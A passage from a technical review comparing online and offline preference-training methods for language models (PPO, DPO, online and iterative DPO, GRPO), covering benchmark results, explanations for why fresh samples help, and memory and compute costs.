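On all four, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, with both online and offline training. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tuning can't easily explain online training's advantage, because the offline results combined many runs with different learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while online training used a single configuration. However, earlier work had tuned that configuration on the summarisation task.

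Several further tests ruled out simple explanations for the gap between online and offline training. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them, but this barely helped except on Chatbot Arena. Training offline on pairs generated by the strong final online policies didn't help much either. The gap also remained with larger policies.

A policy's accuracy at telling good responses from bad ones was also a poor predictor of how well it wrote. When used as classifiers, the offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly and the online policies fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

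Tang and colleagues didn't test PPO because it can't train on stored responses, so there is no offline version with the same loss to compare it with. Their result supports sampling new responses and labelling them with a learned model, but it gives no reason to choose PPO over online DPO or online IPO.

### When PPO loses to online DPO

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, tested that choice with a fixed reward model. They gave DPO, PPO and online DPO the same 50,000 preference pairs, and the two online methods shared a reward model fitted to those pairs. The four tasks had exact reward functions, so no judge was necessary:

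| | Unique nouns | Target words | Likelihood contrast | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

The first task rewards the number of different nouns in a 50-token text, and the second rewards including words from a list of 30. The third rewards text to which a larger model assigns high probability and a smaller one assigns low probability. In the last task, the score is the negative edit distance between the model's worked arithmetic and the correct steps, so a perfect answer scores 0.

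Online DPO won on every task. PPO lost to plain DPO on the second and third tasks, although 6.9 against 6.7 is close to a tie. Since PPO and online DPO had the same reward model and both generated new text, the difference must come from how they used its scores.

The result shows that PPO isn't always the best way to use a reward model, but it may not apply to ordinary chat. The models were small, with 1.3 billion parameters for the arithmetic task and 125 million for the others, and the rewards were much simpler than human preferences. PPO might also have done better with larger batches, since the training used batches of 64, the size at which Xu and colleagues saw it fail on code.

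Those researchers had found the opposite order on HH-RLHF, where PPO scored 0.718 and iterative DPO 0.678. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 chose PPO's answers 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%. Both studies found, however, that DPO with fresh samples beat DPO on the stored pairs alone, at least by reward score.

### Newer comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms the advantage of online training but rarely tests PPO itself. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) finds that online DPO performs about as well as GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value network with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt. Both clearly beat offline DPO, and a version of DPO that samples new responses less often comes close to them. In the controlled summarisation study by Swamy and colleagues, online DPO also outperforms offline DPO when both use the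 same labels and starting model.

Among recent studies, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives the most reason for scepticism. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with identical code for every method. The pairs contained the models' own answers to GSM8K problems, so the study tests mathematics, not human preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, and the online method is a form of GRPO.

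| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 |
| GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 |

The online method's 8.9-point lead at the larger model size doesn't appear at the smaller one. Two other versions of GRPO did badly in the same study. One scored 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, far below the untrained model, so sampling new answers doesn't guarantee improvement. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, five methods finished within 0.54 points of each other, and the online method fell from first place to fourth.

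Li suggests that the choice of algorithm matters most where the answer's format affects the score. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when the scorer accepted any format and 10.7% when it required a particular one. Some of the gaps between methods may therefore reflect how well a model learned to format its answers.

The same study tested 19 variants of DPO against the original, with five runs each, and found none that was significantly better. It included no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the online advantage grows or disappears in larger models. DPO trailed supervised fine-tuning by five points at 1.5 billion parameters but led it by seven at 7 billion, where it reached 83.9%.

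The finding that online training beats offline training has held up since 2024, at least on average. But none of these newer studies trains PPO and DPO on exactly the same human-labelled pairs, so the narrower claim that PPO beats DPO on a static dataset of human preferences still depends mainly on experiments with Llama 2.

### Unequal conditions

A comparison can favour one method even when both are given the same dataset. *TaP* (2025) trains the reward model on a random half of each preference dataset and uses the other half for PPO and DPO. PPO therefore depends on different labels from DPO, and each method learns from only half the available judgments. For one 3-billion-parameter policy, the reward model also started from a 14-billion-parameter network, so any advantage for PPO in that case could come from the larger network's better language ability.

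Tuning is harder to equalise because the methods need different settings. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a newsletter article from late 2023, called the early evidence inconclusive for this reason. It cites an Nvidia comparison in which PPO did slightly better, but DPO used a learning rate of 0.000009, about 18 times the rate of around 0.0000005 that successful DPO models had needed. The inventors of DPO had the opposite problem, because their PPO runs fell short of what the true reward allowed. The winning method has often been the one the researchers understood better, which makes the offline sweep by Tang and colleagues especially valuable.

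The choice of judge can also bias a comparison. Many studies use GPT-4 or a reward model in place of people, and both can reward length or style. In Ivison and colleagues' results, PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on the model-judged AlpacaEval 2 and also did better on the first AlpacaEval. Yet its average for instruction following was only 0.1 points higher, so it must have lost by about three points or more on IFEval, the third benchmark in that category. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions about things such as length and format. Whether PPO appeared better or worse than DPO therefore depended on which of these benchmarks a study used.

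Benchmarks may also be too noisy to detect small differences. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B on two sets of preference pairs that differed in their prompts. They used a 340-billion-parameter reward model both to label the pairs and to score the results, so they knew exactly which preferences the training should satisfy. The reward model's scores clearly separated the two trained models, but MT-Bench scores varied so much over three runs that they showed almost nothing. A gap of less than a point between PPO and DPO on such a benchmark means little unless it recurs across several datasets, as it did for Ivison and colleagues.

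### The size of the gap

On ordinary chat, the difference between PPO and DPO is small, and which one wins depends on the task and the judge. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO 56% of the time on HH-RLHF, counting ties as half a win for each. On the same dataset, PPO's average over the 11 benchmarks was only 0.1 points higher. In 2023, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, though that PPO was probably poorly trained.

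For mathematics and code, PPO's advantage from preference labels alone is best estimated at one to three points. Ivison and colleagues report up to 2.5 points in mathematics. The gap is much larger when a program can check the answers. With test cases as the reward, PPO led iterative DPO by 10 points on introductory APPS problems at 34 billion parameters, and by 19 points on CodeContests. A developer who has preference pairs but no such check shouldn't expect gains that large from PPO.

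## Why would new samples help if they carry no new human judgments?

PPO and online DPO train on new responses labeled by a reward model. If that reward model was fitted to the fixed dataset, its labels can't contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does. Yet training on them usually gives a better policy than training on the dataset directly. Swamy and colleagues tested five explanations for this and proposed a sixth.

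### A comparison with one optimiser

PPO and DPO differ in both algorithm and data, so Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both the offline and online routes. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 117,000 Reddit summaries. Offline DPO then made one pass over about 93,000 preference pairs. For the online route, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and used it to pick the best and worst of 25 new summaries per prompt. To save compute, they sampled all the new summaries from the policy in one batch before training. Both routes used the same β, learning rate and number of updates.

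With GPT-4o as the judge on 600 test prompts, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. A round of online DPO also improved the policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the stored pairs did. The researchers had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results, so poor tuning can't explain its lower win rate.

The new pairs still differed from the stored ones in more than their labels. The policy itself generated the new summaries, while various models generated the stored ones. Pairing the best and worst of 25 summaries also gives a sharper contrast than most stored pairs have.

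### Five explanations

Perhaps responses that the policy is likely to generate are more useful for training. Tang and colleagues favoured this view after their tests ruled out alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why such responses would help. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling, as in the toy case with A, B and C.

They also prove that new samples do nothing by themselves in a simplified version of SPIN, a method that treats human demonstrations as preferred responses and the policy's own samples as rejected ones. Training pushes down the log-probability of each sampled response. Averaged over all the responses the policy might write, these pushes equal a change in total probability, which is always 1, so they cancel out and leave ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Any benefit from sampling must therefore come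 from the scores. This doesn't make sampling unnecessary in practice, because nobody can calculate the best policy exactly for a real language model.

A second explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference, as coverage theory suggests. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. HyPO adds the missing KL penalty and still falls short of full online methods, while SimPO does well without any reference policy. They also point out that both routes in their experiment used the same regulariser. This argument is weak, because DPO's loss controls only the relative odds of the responses in its pairs, and the online pairs contained text the policy was likely to write.

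New samples might instead make the best policy easier to find, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the original clues allow only one solution. To test this, the researchers generated and scored summaries for the fine-tuning prompts as well, which nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate barely changed, so the extra samples evidently didn't help, but the first batch may already have provided whatever computational benefit was available.

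The fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of some problems, such as solving a maze. A reward model can learn to recognise a successful route from a few successes and varied failures, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every square. To test whether it was also true of summaries, they built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both responses and GPT-4o chose the better one. Online DPO still improved the finished offline policy, so the reward model's usefulness didn't depend on varied data.

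In the same experiment, however, online DPO that started from the fine-tuned model only roughly matched offline DPO, whereas in the main experiment it had scored at least 10 points higher. Swamy and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of samples. The advantage disappeared once the stored responses also came from the starting policy, which suggests that much of it depended on where the responses came from. But the labeller had also changed, from people to the same model that judged the results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the responses' source.

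The last of the five explanations is that reward models judge unfamiliar responses better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with the log-probabilities of a policy trained without a reference. On held-out pairs from the dataset, the ordinary reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each picked the best of N new summaries, as N grew. Since the difference already exists on familiar data, better generalisation can't be the root cause, because it doesn't explain why two networks with the same starting point and the same labels differ in the first place.

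### When judging is easier than writing

One favored explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute without being able to solve it. In RLHF, the policy produces answers and the reward model checks them.

This alone doesn't favour RLHF. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, as the equivalence theorems assume, both searches have the same number of candidates. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The two stages then divide the work:

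1. Fitting the reward model finds a relatively simple reward that explains the labels.
2. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for that reward, however complicated the policy may be.

RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. In classical learning theory, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If a network could represent $2^{1000}$ different rewards, of which $2^{20}$ were simple, searching only the simple ones would require about a fiftieth as many labels.

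Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO-style training would match RLHF if it were restricted to the same policies, provided that the reinforcement learning is exact and the resulting policy's own reward is also simple. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by fitting a reward model and optimising against it. As with sparse rewards, the advantage comes from a correct assumption about the reward, and the samples only help apply it.

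### Tasks with little or no gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues first checked that judging ordinary summaries was easy. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's own size, and larger ones did no better. So judging needs little model capacity, but the hypothesis requires that it need few labels, which this result does not show.

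The next experiment made the summaries easier to write by asking for only two words, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. A round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

Another test made judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. To score summaries exactly, a reward model would have to store the reference summary for every post, and a model that had stored them could write them out. Online DPO did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

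Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. The ROUGE-L score depends on the exact wording of a reference summary, which the post doesn't determine. That makes the score hard for a reward model to learn, and a bad reward model wouldn't help under any explanation of why online training works.

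Varying the amount of data also tests the hypothesis. With unlimited labels the gap should vanish, because the labels alone would determine the best policy. Yet it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when the researchers used different fractions of the dataset. They suggest that reward models learn more complicated rewards as the data grows, though each reward is still simpler than its best policy, and that summarisation would need far more labels to close the gap. They may be right, but a hypothesis consistent with both a constant gap and a shrinking one is hard to refute with this kind of experiment. Shi and colleagues' finding that a separate reward model helps most when labels are scarce is closer to the prediction, though it concerns rewards and not policies.

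Swamy and colleagues concede that the other factors are hard to rule out conclusively, and say only that those factors "are not the whole story". Their own hypothesis is the one they found least evidence against. They expect larger gaps on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents. PPO's large lead on programming problems doesn't confirm this, because the test cases supplied new information.

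### Why implicit rewards are less accurate

Swamy and colleagues also use the generation-verification gap to explain why DPO's implicit reward ranks held-out pairs less accurately. On this view, DPO has to learn to write good responses in order to judge them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it doesn't have to.

Implicit rewards depend on changes in probability, so a correct response can have a much higher reward than an incorrect one and still be very unlikely. Razin and colleagues prove that separating correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ need not raise the total probability of correct ones by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may still produce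 one only about once in 45,000.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit each point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a Pythia model with one billion parameters ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly by its implicit reward, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the Pythia model couldn't write a single correct route, even for the networks in its training data.

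Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose training teaches a model to prefer "Yes" over "No", and only the output layer can change. The explicit model's score for "Certainly" also rises if its embedding resembles that of "Yes". Training the implicit reward changes only the entries for "Yes" and "No", so the gap between "Certainly" and "Never" stays at zero. The researchers prove that under these conditions an implicit reward does no better than guessing on unseen one-token answers.

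With longer answers, an implicit reward can do worse than guessing, because different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. In one experiment, four models were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When the answers were reworded, explicit reward models ranked every pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

The difference was smaller on real datasets. This table shows the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

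| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
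| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models performed better on new wording, but implicit rewards scored ten points higher when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. Dependence on wording therefore can't be the only difference between them, and Razin and colleagues leave the other causes open.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had found a more consistent advantage for explicit reward models. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On familiar data the two did equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower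 on average and 7 points lower at worst. Those datasets covered chat, summaries and question answering, which may be why the study didn't reproduce the reversal on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues also trained DPO for two passes over the data but the explicit reward models for only one, which may have helped the implicit rewards on familiar pairs.

They then used each kind of reward to label new samples for online DPO. Offline DPO had raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. One round with the explicit reward model raised it to 13.6%, and one round with DPO's own implicit reward raised it to 11.0%. A second round added little in either case. So sampling helped a little even without a separate reward model, but most of the gain depended on having one. The new rounds also used different prompts, which may have contributed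 to both gains.

These findings suggest that new samples help because an explicit reward model can extend the dataset's judgments to differently worded responses, using what the network learned in pretraining about which responses have similar meanings. Online training then passes these extended judgments on to the policy. Razin and colleagues suggest that DPO's dependence on wording may help explain why it falls behind RLHF, though they measured the accuracy of rewards and trained no RLHF policies. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well a policy writes, since Tang and colleagues' online policies wrote better answers than offline ones but were worse at ranking stored pairs.

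### Where the best responses lie

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that new samples are most useful when the best responses are unlikely under the reference policy. They created three sets of preference pairs with simple rules. In the first, the shorter response always won, so the ideal response was far shorter than those the reference policy normally produced. In the second, the response closer to the average length won, so the reference policy was already near the ideal. The third also favoured short responses, but they cut 95% of the stored responses to short lengths, so the dataset no longer resembled the reference policy's output.

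They trained a reward model on each set and ran PPO with different batch sizes. A larger batch takes more updates to use up, so more of the updates rely on samples from an outdated policy. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results on both tasks that favoured short responses. On the third task, where the average length was ideal, freshness made little difference. When they compared whole methods, online DPO beat both PPO and offline DPO on the two short-response tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on the third.

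Suppose the reference policy writes answers of about 200 words and the stored pairs teach the reward model that shorter is better. After some training the policy writes 150 words, and the reward model can compare those answers with still shorter ones. Each round moves the policy further in a direction the labels support, to lengths that the stored pairs rarely include. This works only if the learned rule still holds at those lengths. If the reward model wrongly scored C at 3, the same process would lead the policy to C.

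On the short-response tasks, where the best possible response is empty and so as easy to write as to recognise, online DPO still found a better policy than offline DPO, and did so faster. This also counts against the view that online training helps only when writing is harder than judging. It seems that sampling can also help with the search for a good policy, as the Sudoku analogy suggests, at least when that policy is far from the reference.

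Sampling also has limits. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 survey, describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what the policy already produces. If a response has a one-in-a-thousand chance per sample, 25 samples will include it only about 2.5% of the time. The policy can reach unlikely responses through a series of small improvements, but it can't learn from a kind of response it never generates.

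Tajwar and colleagues also found that fresher samples helped on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic set of instructions, when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with two simpler online algorithms. They expect real preference data to resemble the short-response tasks in one respect, because labellers often favour answers much longer than those the reference policy writes. The benefit should then depend on how far the policy has to move to fit the labels.

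### Evidence from later work

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that learning to judge can be easier than learning to produce, but little of it tests the idea on a fixed set of human preferences. A robotics paper, *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), relies on a theorem by Setlur and colleagues about learning from experts who solve the same problem in different ways. With $n$ examples, a policy that imitates the experts has a shortfall of at least order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the shortfall of a method that learns a verifier can shrink in proportion to $1/n$. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, that is 0.01 compared with 0.0001. But the theorem compares verifiers with imitation, so it does not directly cover DPO, which also learns from rejected responses.

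*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned verifier can turn a weak generator into one that usually produces correct chains of reasoning. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the whole chain correctly about once in a million attempts. If a reliable verifier checks each step and the model can retry the wrong ones, it finishes the chain in about 40 attempted steps on average. But that verifier learns whether individual steps are correct, which is much more informative than a preference between two finished answers, and the model still uses it when answering questions.

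Model size may matter too. *Aletheia* (2026) trained language models to judge computer code, using either DPO on stored pairs or GRPO on new samples. GRPO's lead in picking the best of several programs fell from 23.3 points with 1.5-billion-parameter models to 6.7 points with 14-billion-parameter models. GRPO training checked each new verdict against a known answer, so the new samples added information. Because the models were learning to judge code rather than write it, GRPO's lead also suggests that a difference in difficulty between judging and writing is not the only reason online training helps.

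## What does each method cost, and what lies between them?

PPO needs more compute and memory than DPO, mainly because it trains a value network alongside the policy and generates text throughout training. Several later methods drop one of these two steps. Most of them still rely on scores from a reward model or a judge, so they keep some or all of PPO's exposure to reward errors.

### Memory

Training a parameter takes far more memory than storing it. In a common setup, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. A network of 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB when trained and 16 GB when frozen.

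| Method | Networks that train | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference policy, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 160 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| GRPO with a program as judge and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 128 GB |

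These estimates assume networks of equal size. They leave out activations (the intermediate results that training keeps for computing gradients) and any separate copy of the policy used to generate text. PPO would need at least four 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs), and DPO at least two. Training the reward model takes 128 GB, but this happens before PPO starts and can use the same GPUs.

DPO can train without running the reference policy, because neither that policy nor the stored responses change. The developer runs the reference policy over the dataset once beforehand and saves its log-probabilities. The open post-training report *Tulu 3* (2024) describes doing this for a 70-billion-parameter model and also processing the preferred and rejected responses separately to save activation memory. Together, the two changes barely affected the training loss. Online methods can't compute these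 probabilities in advance, because the responses don't exist yet.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory both methods need by freezing the original network and training small added matrices. PPO's four networks then take about 64 GB, plus the added matrices. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) used LoRA for the policy and value networks, and omitted a comparison with full PPO training because of its "extreme cost".

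### Training time

*ReaL* (2024) divides one PPO iteration into six operations: one round of generation, three passes over the finished responses and two training updates. A network can process a finished response in one pass, but it has to generate a new one token by token. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the total time.

The share of time spent on generation varies a lot. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a typical PPO step took 582 seconds, of which generation took 181, or 31%. Updating the policy took 160 seconds and updating the value network took 151. Longer answers increase generation's share. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on reasoning models whose responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In one typical run, each step took 1,000 seconds because generation took that long, while the training that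 ran alongside it needed only 125 seconds.

For their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they used seven machines for generation and two for training, and the training machines were idle 75% of the time. They estimate that generation used about 14 times as much compute as training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they report a ratio of about 5, but 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, with the same idle time, would give a ratio of 10.

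Ivison and colleagues give the clearest comparison of total time. With a 13-billion-parameter policy and the UltraFeedback dataset, PPO took three days and its reward model took about another ten hours. DPO took nine hours, roughly a ninth of that combined time. The researchers used two sizes of computing cluster and don't say which one ran DPO, so PPO and its reward model could have used up to 18 times as much compute as DPO.

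*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar ratio, with 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for offline methods other than DPO. Its PPO system was not fully optimised, so better engineering would probably have narrowed the gap. New infrastructure for Olmo 3, for example, cut one reinforcement learning run from about 15 days to 6.

PPO isn't always much slower than DPO. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), PPO's performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on eight GPUs, while DPO took less than three hours on four. That is under 16 GPU-hours for PPO, excluding reward model training, and under 12 for DPO. A developer who stops PPO early and works with short answers may therefore need little extra compute.

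Compute use also varies widely for a single method. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates about 152 GPU-hours for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on 64 GPUs, or 5,760 GPU-hours. Doubling the number of responses per prompt nearly doubled the running time. The amount of text a developer generates can affect compute use more than the choice between two online algorithms.

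### Tuning

A single DPO run takes little compute, but developers usually need more than one. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The best combination gained only 176 points over the fine-tuned starting model, and the worst combinations scored below it.

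Good settings for one model or dataset often didn't carry over to another. Loss on held-out pairs was again a poor guide to quality, with a rank correlation with benchmark performance between 0.10 and 0.18. At the smallest size, the model with the lowest loss was the worst at chat. Tuning DPO therefore also requires generating and judging answers.

Mahadik and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings on every model. Ivison and colleagues' DPO run took nine hours, so nine such runs would take 81 hours, about as long as one PPO run with its reward model. The search can take less time, because results after 20–30% of training already gave useful information about which settings would do well.

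PPO needs tuning too, and each attempt usually takes more compute. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that the KL coefficient and the batch size mattered most for stable training. Its runs used LoRA and took only 32 GPU-hours each. A developer training all the weights of a large model may have enough compute for only a few attempts, which helps explain the badly tuned PPO baselines in early comparisons.

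### Removing the value network

PPO compares each reward with the value network's prediction. A simpler family of methods is based on REINFORCE, an older algorithm that raises or lowers a whole response's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be an average of other rewards, which removes the need for a value network.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

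$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage. PPO's value network can give credit to particular tokens, so GRPO loses some detail but uses less memory. The original version of GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ettinger and colleagues left out this division because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all the responses get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

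GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which matters only when the policy trains more than once on the same batch. If GRPO makes one update per batch and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its reward term is REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline.

None of this corrects the reward. Suppose the reward model again scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 3, and the policy samples A twice, B once and C once. The average is 1.25, so C has an advantage of 1.75 and each copy of A has −0.25. Training then makes C, the worst answer, more likely and A, the best, less likely. If the reward model had correctly scored C at −1, the average would have been 0.25 and each copy of A would have had an advantage of 0.75.

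A value network that had learned the average proxy reward of 0.56 would still give A an advantage of 0.44 in this group. Over many groups, GRPO also pushes A upwards on average, but both methods push C up the most. GRPO therefore removes the need to train and run a value network, and avoids that network's prediction errors, but it is as exposed as PPO to errors in the reward model.

*Unlocking the Critic* reports that freezing the value network instead of training it cut the step time from 582 to 421 seconds, or 28%, and peak memory by 9.4 GB per GPU. GRPO removes the network altogether, but it has to generate several responses per prompt, which can take as much time as removing the network saves.

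### Fine-tuning on the best of N

Best-of-N sampling can also produce training data. The developer fine-tunes the policy to imitate the responses that the reward model selects, so ordinary supervised training replaces both PPO and the DPO loss. The developer trains only the policy, which doesn't have to be in memory at the same time as the reward model.

Sampling takes most of the compute. In *AlpacaFarm*, drawing 16 responses for each of 20,000 prompts took about four hours on eight GPUs, and fine-tuning took less than one. The total of up to 40 GPU-hours was more than either PPO or DPO used in the same study.

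A single round limits how far the policy can move. The KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. But the policy also learns to imitate the reward model's mistakes. For example, the miscored answer C would be selected for 28% of prompts. Each further round starts from a policy that already favours C, so the limit no longer applies to the total change.

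### From stored responses to fresh ones

A reward model can also label a fixed set of responses. The developer generates the responses once, scores them with the reward model, forms preference pairs and runs DPO on them. Training then needs neither generation nor the reward model. The reward model's mistakes on the stored responses remain, but the policy can't keep finding new ones during training.

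In the toy case, suppose the developer samples eight responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. C appears in about 15% of the groups, and the reward model labels it as the better response each time. DPO on the stored pairs makes C more likely, but the share of pairs containing it stays at about 15%. If the policy generates a new set after training, C appears more often, and the reward model again labels it as better. Refreshing the responses can therefore increase both the benefit of a good reward model and the harm from a bad one.

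**Iterative DPO** generates new responses from the policy a few times during training. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an early recipe in *RLHF Workflow*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and fitted a reward model to a broad mixture of open preference datasets. In each of three rounds, the policy answered 20,000 prompts several times (the paper gives both 8 and 16 responses per prompt). They used the reward model to select the best and worst answers to each prompt, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Each round continued from the previous policy but kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference, which halved the training time compared with starting over.

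The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2% after fine-tuning, 22.5% with ordinary DPO and 31.3% with iterative DPO. The corresponding MT-Bench scores were 7.69, 8.17 and 8.46. Part of iterative DPO's gain over ordinary DPO may come from the wide range of judgments used to train its reward model, so these results don't isolate the effect of fresh responses.

In the same study, the result depended on the reward model. With UltraRM-13B, another open reward model that favoured long answers more strongly, the win rate was 20.7%, lower than ordinary DPO achieved without any new samples. Adding a small length penalty to the original reward model's scores shortened the average answer from 656 to 382 tokens and raised the win rate to 38.1%. But the score fell from 29.1 to 22.1 on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. Dong and colleagues suspect that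 Arena-Hard itself favours long answers.

**Semi-online DPO** refreshes the responses more often. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the copy of the model that generates responses received the policy's latest parameters. This ranged from never in the offline version, which generated every response with the starting model, to after every update in the online version.

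For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 real user prompts. The table gives accuracy on Math500, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 as judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard scores as judged by GPT-4o:

| | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
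| DPO, copied every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, copied every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copied every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

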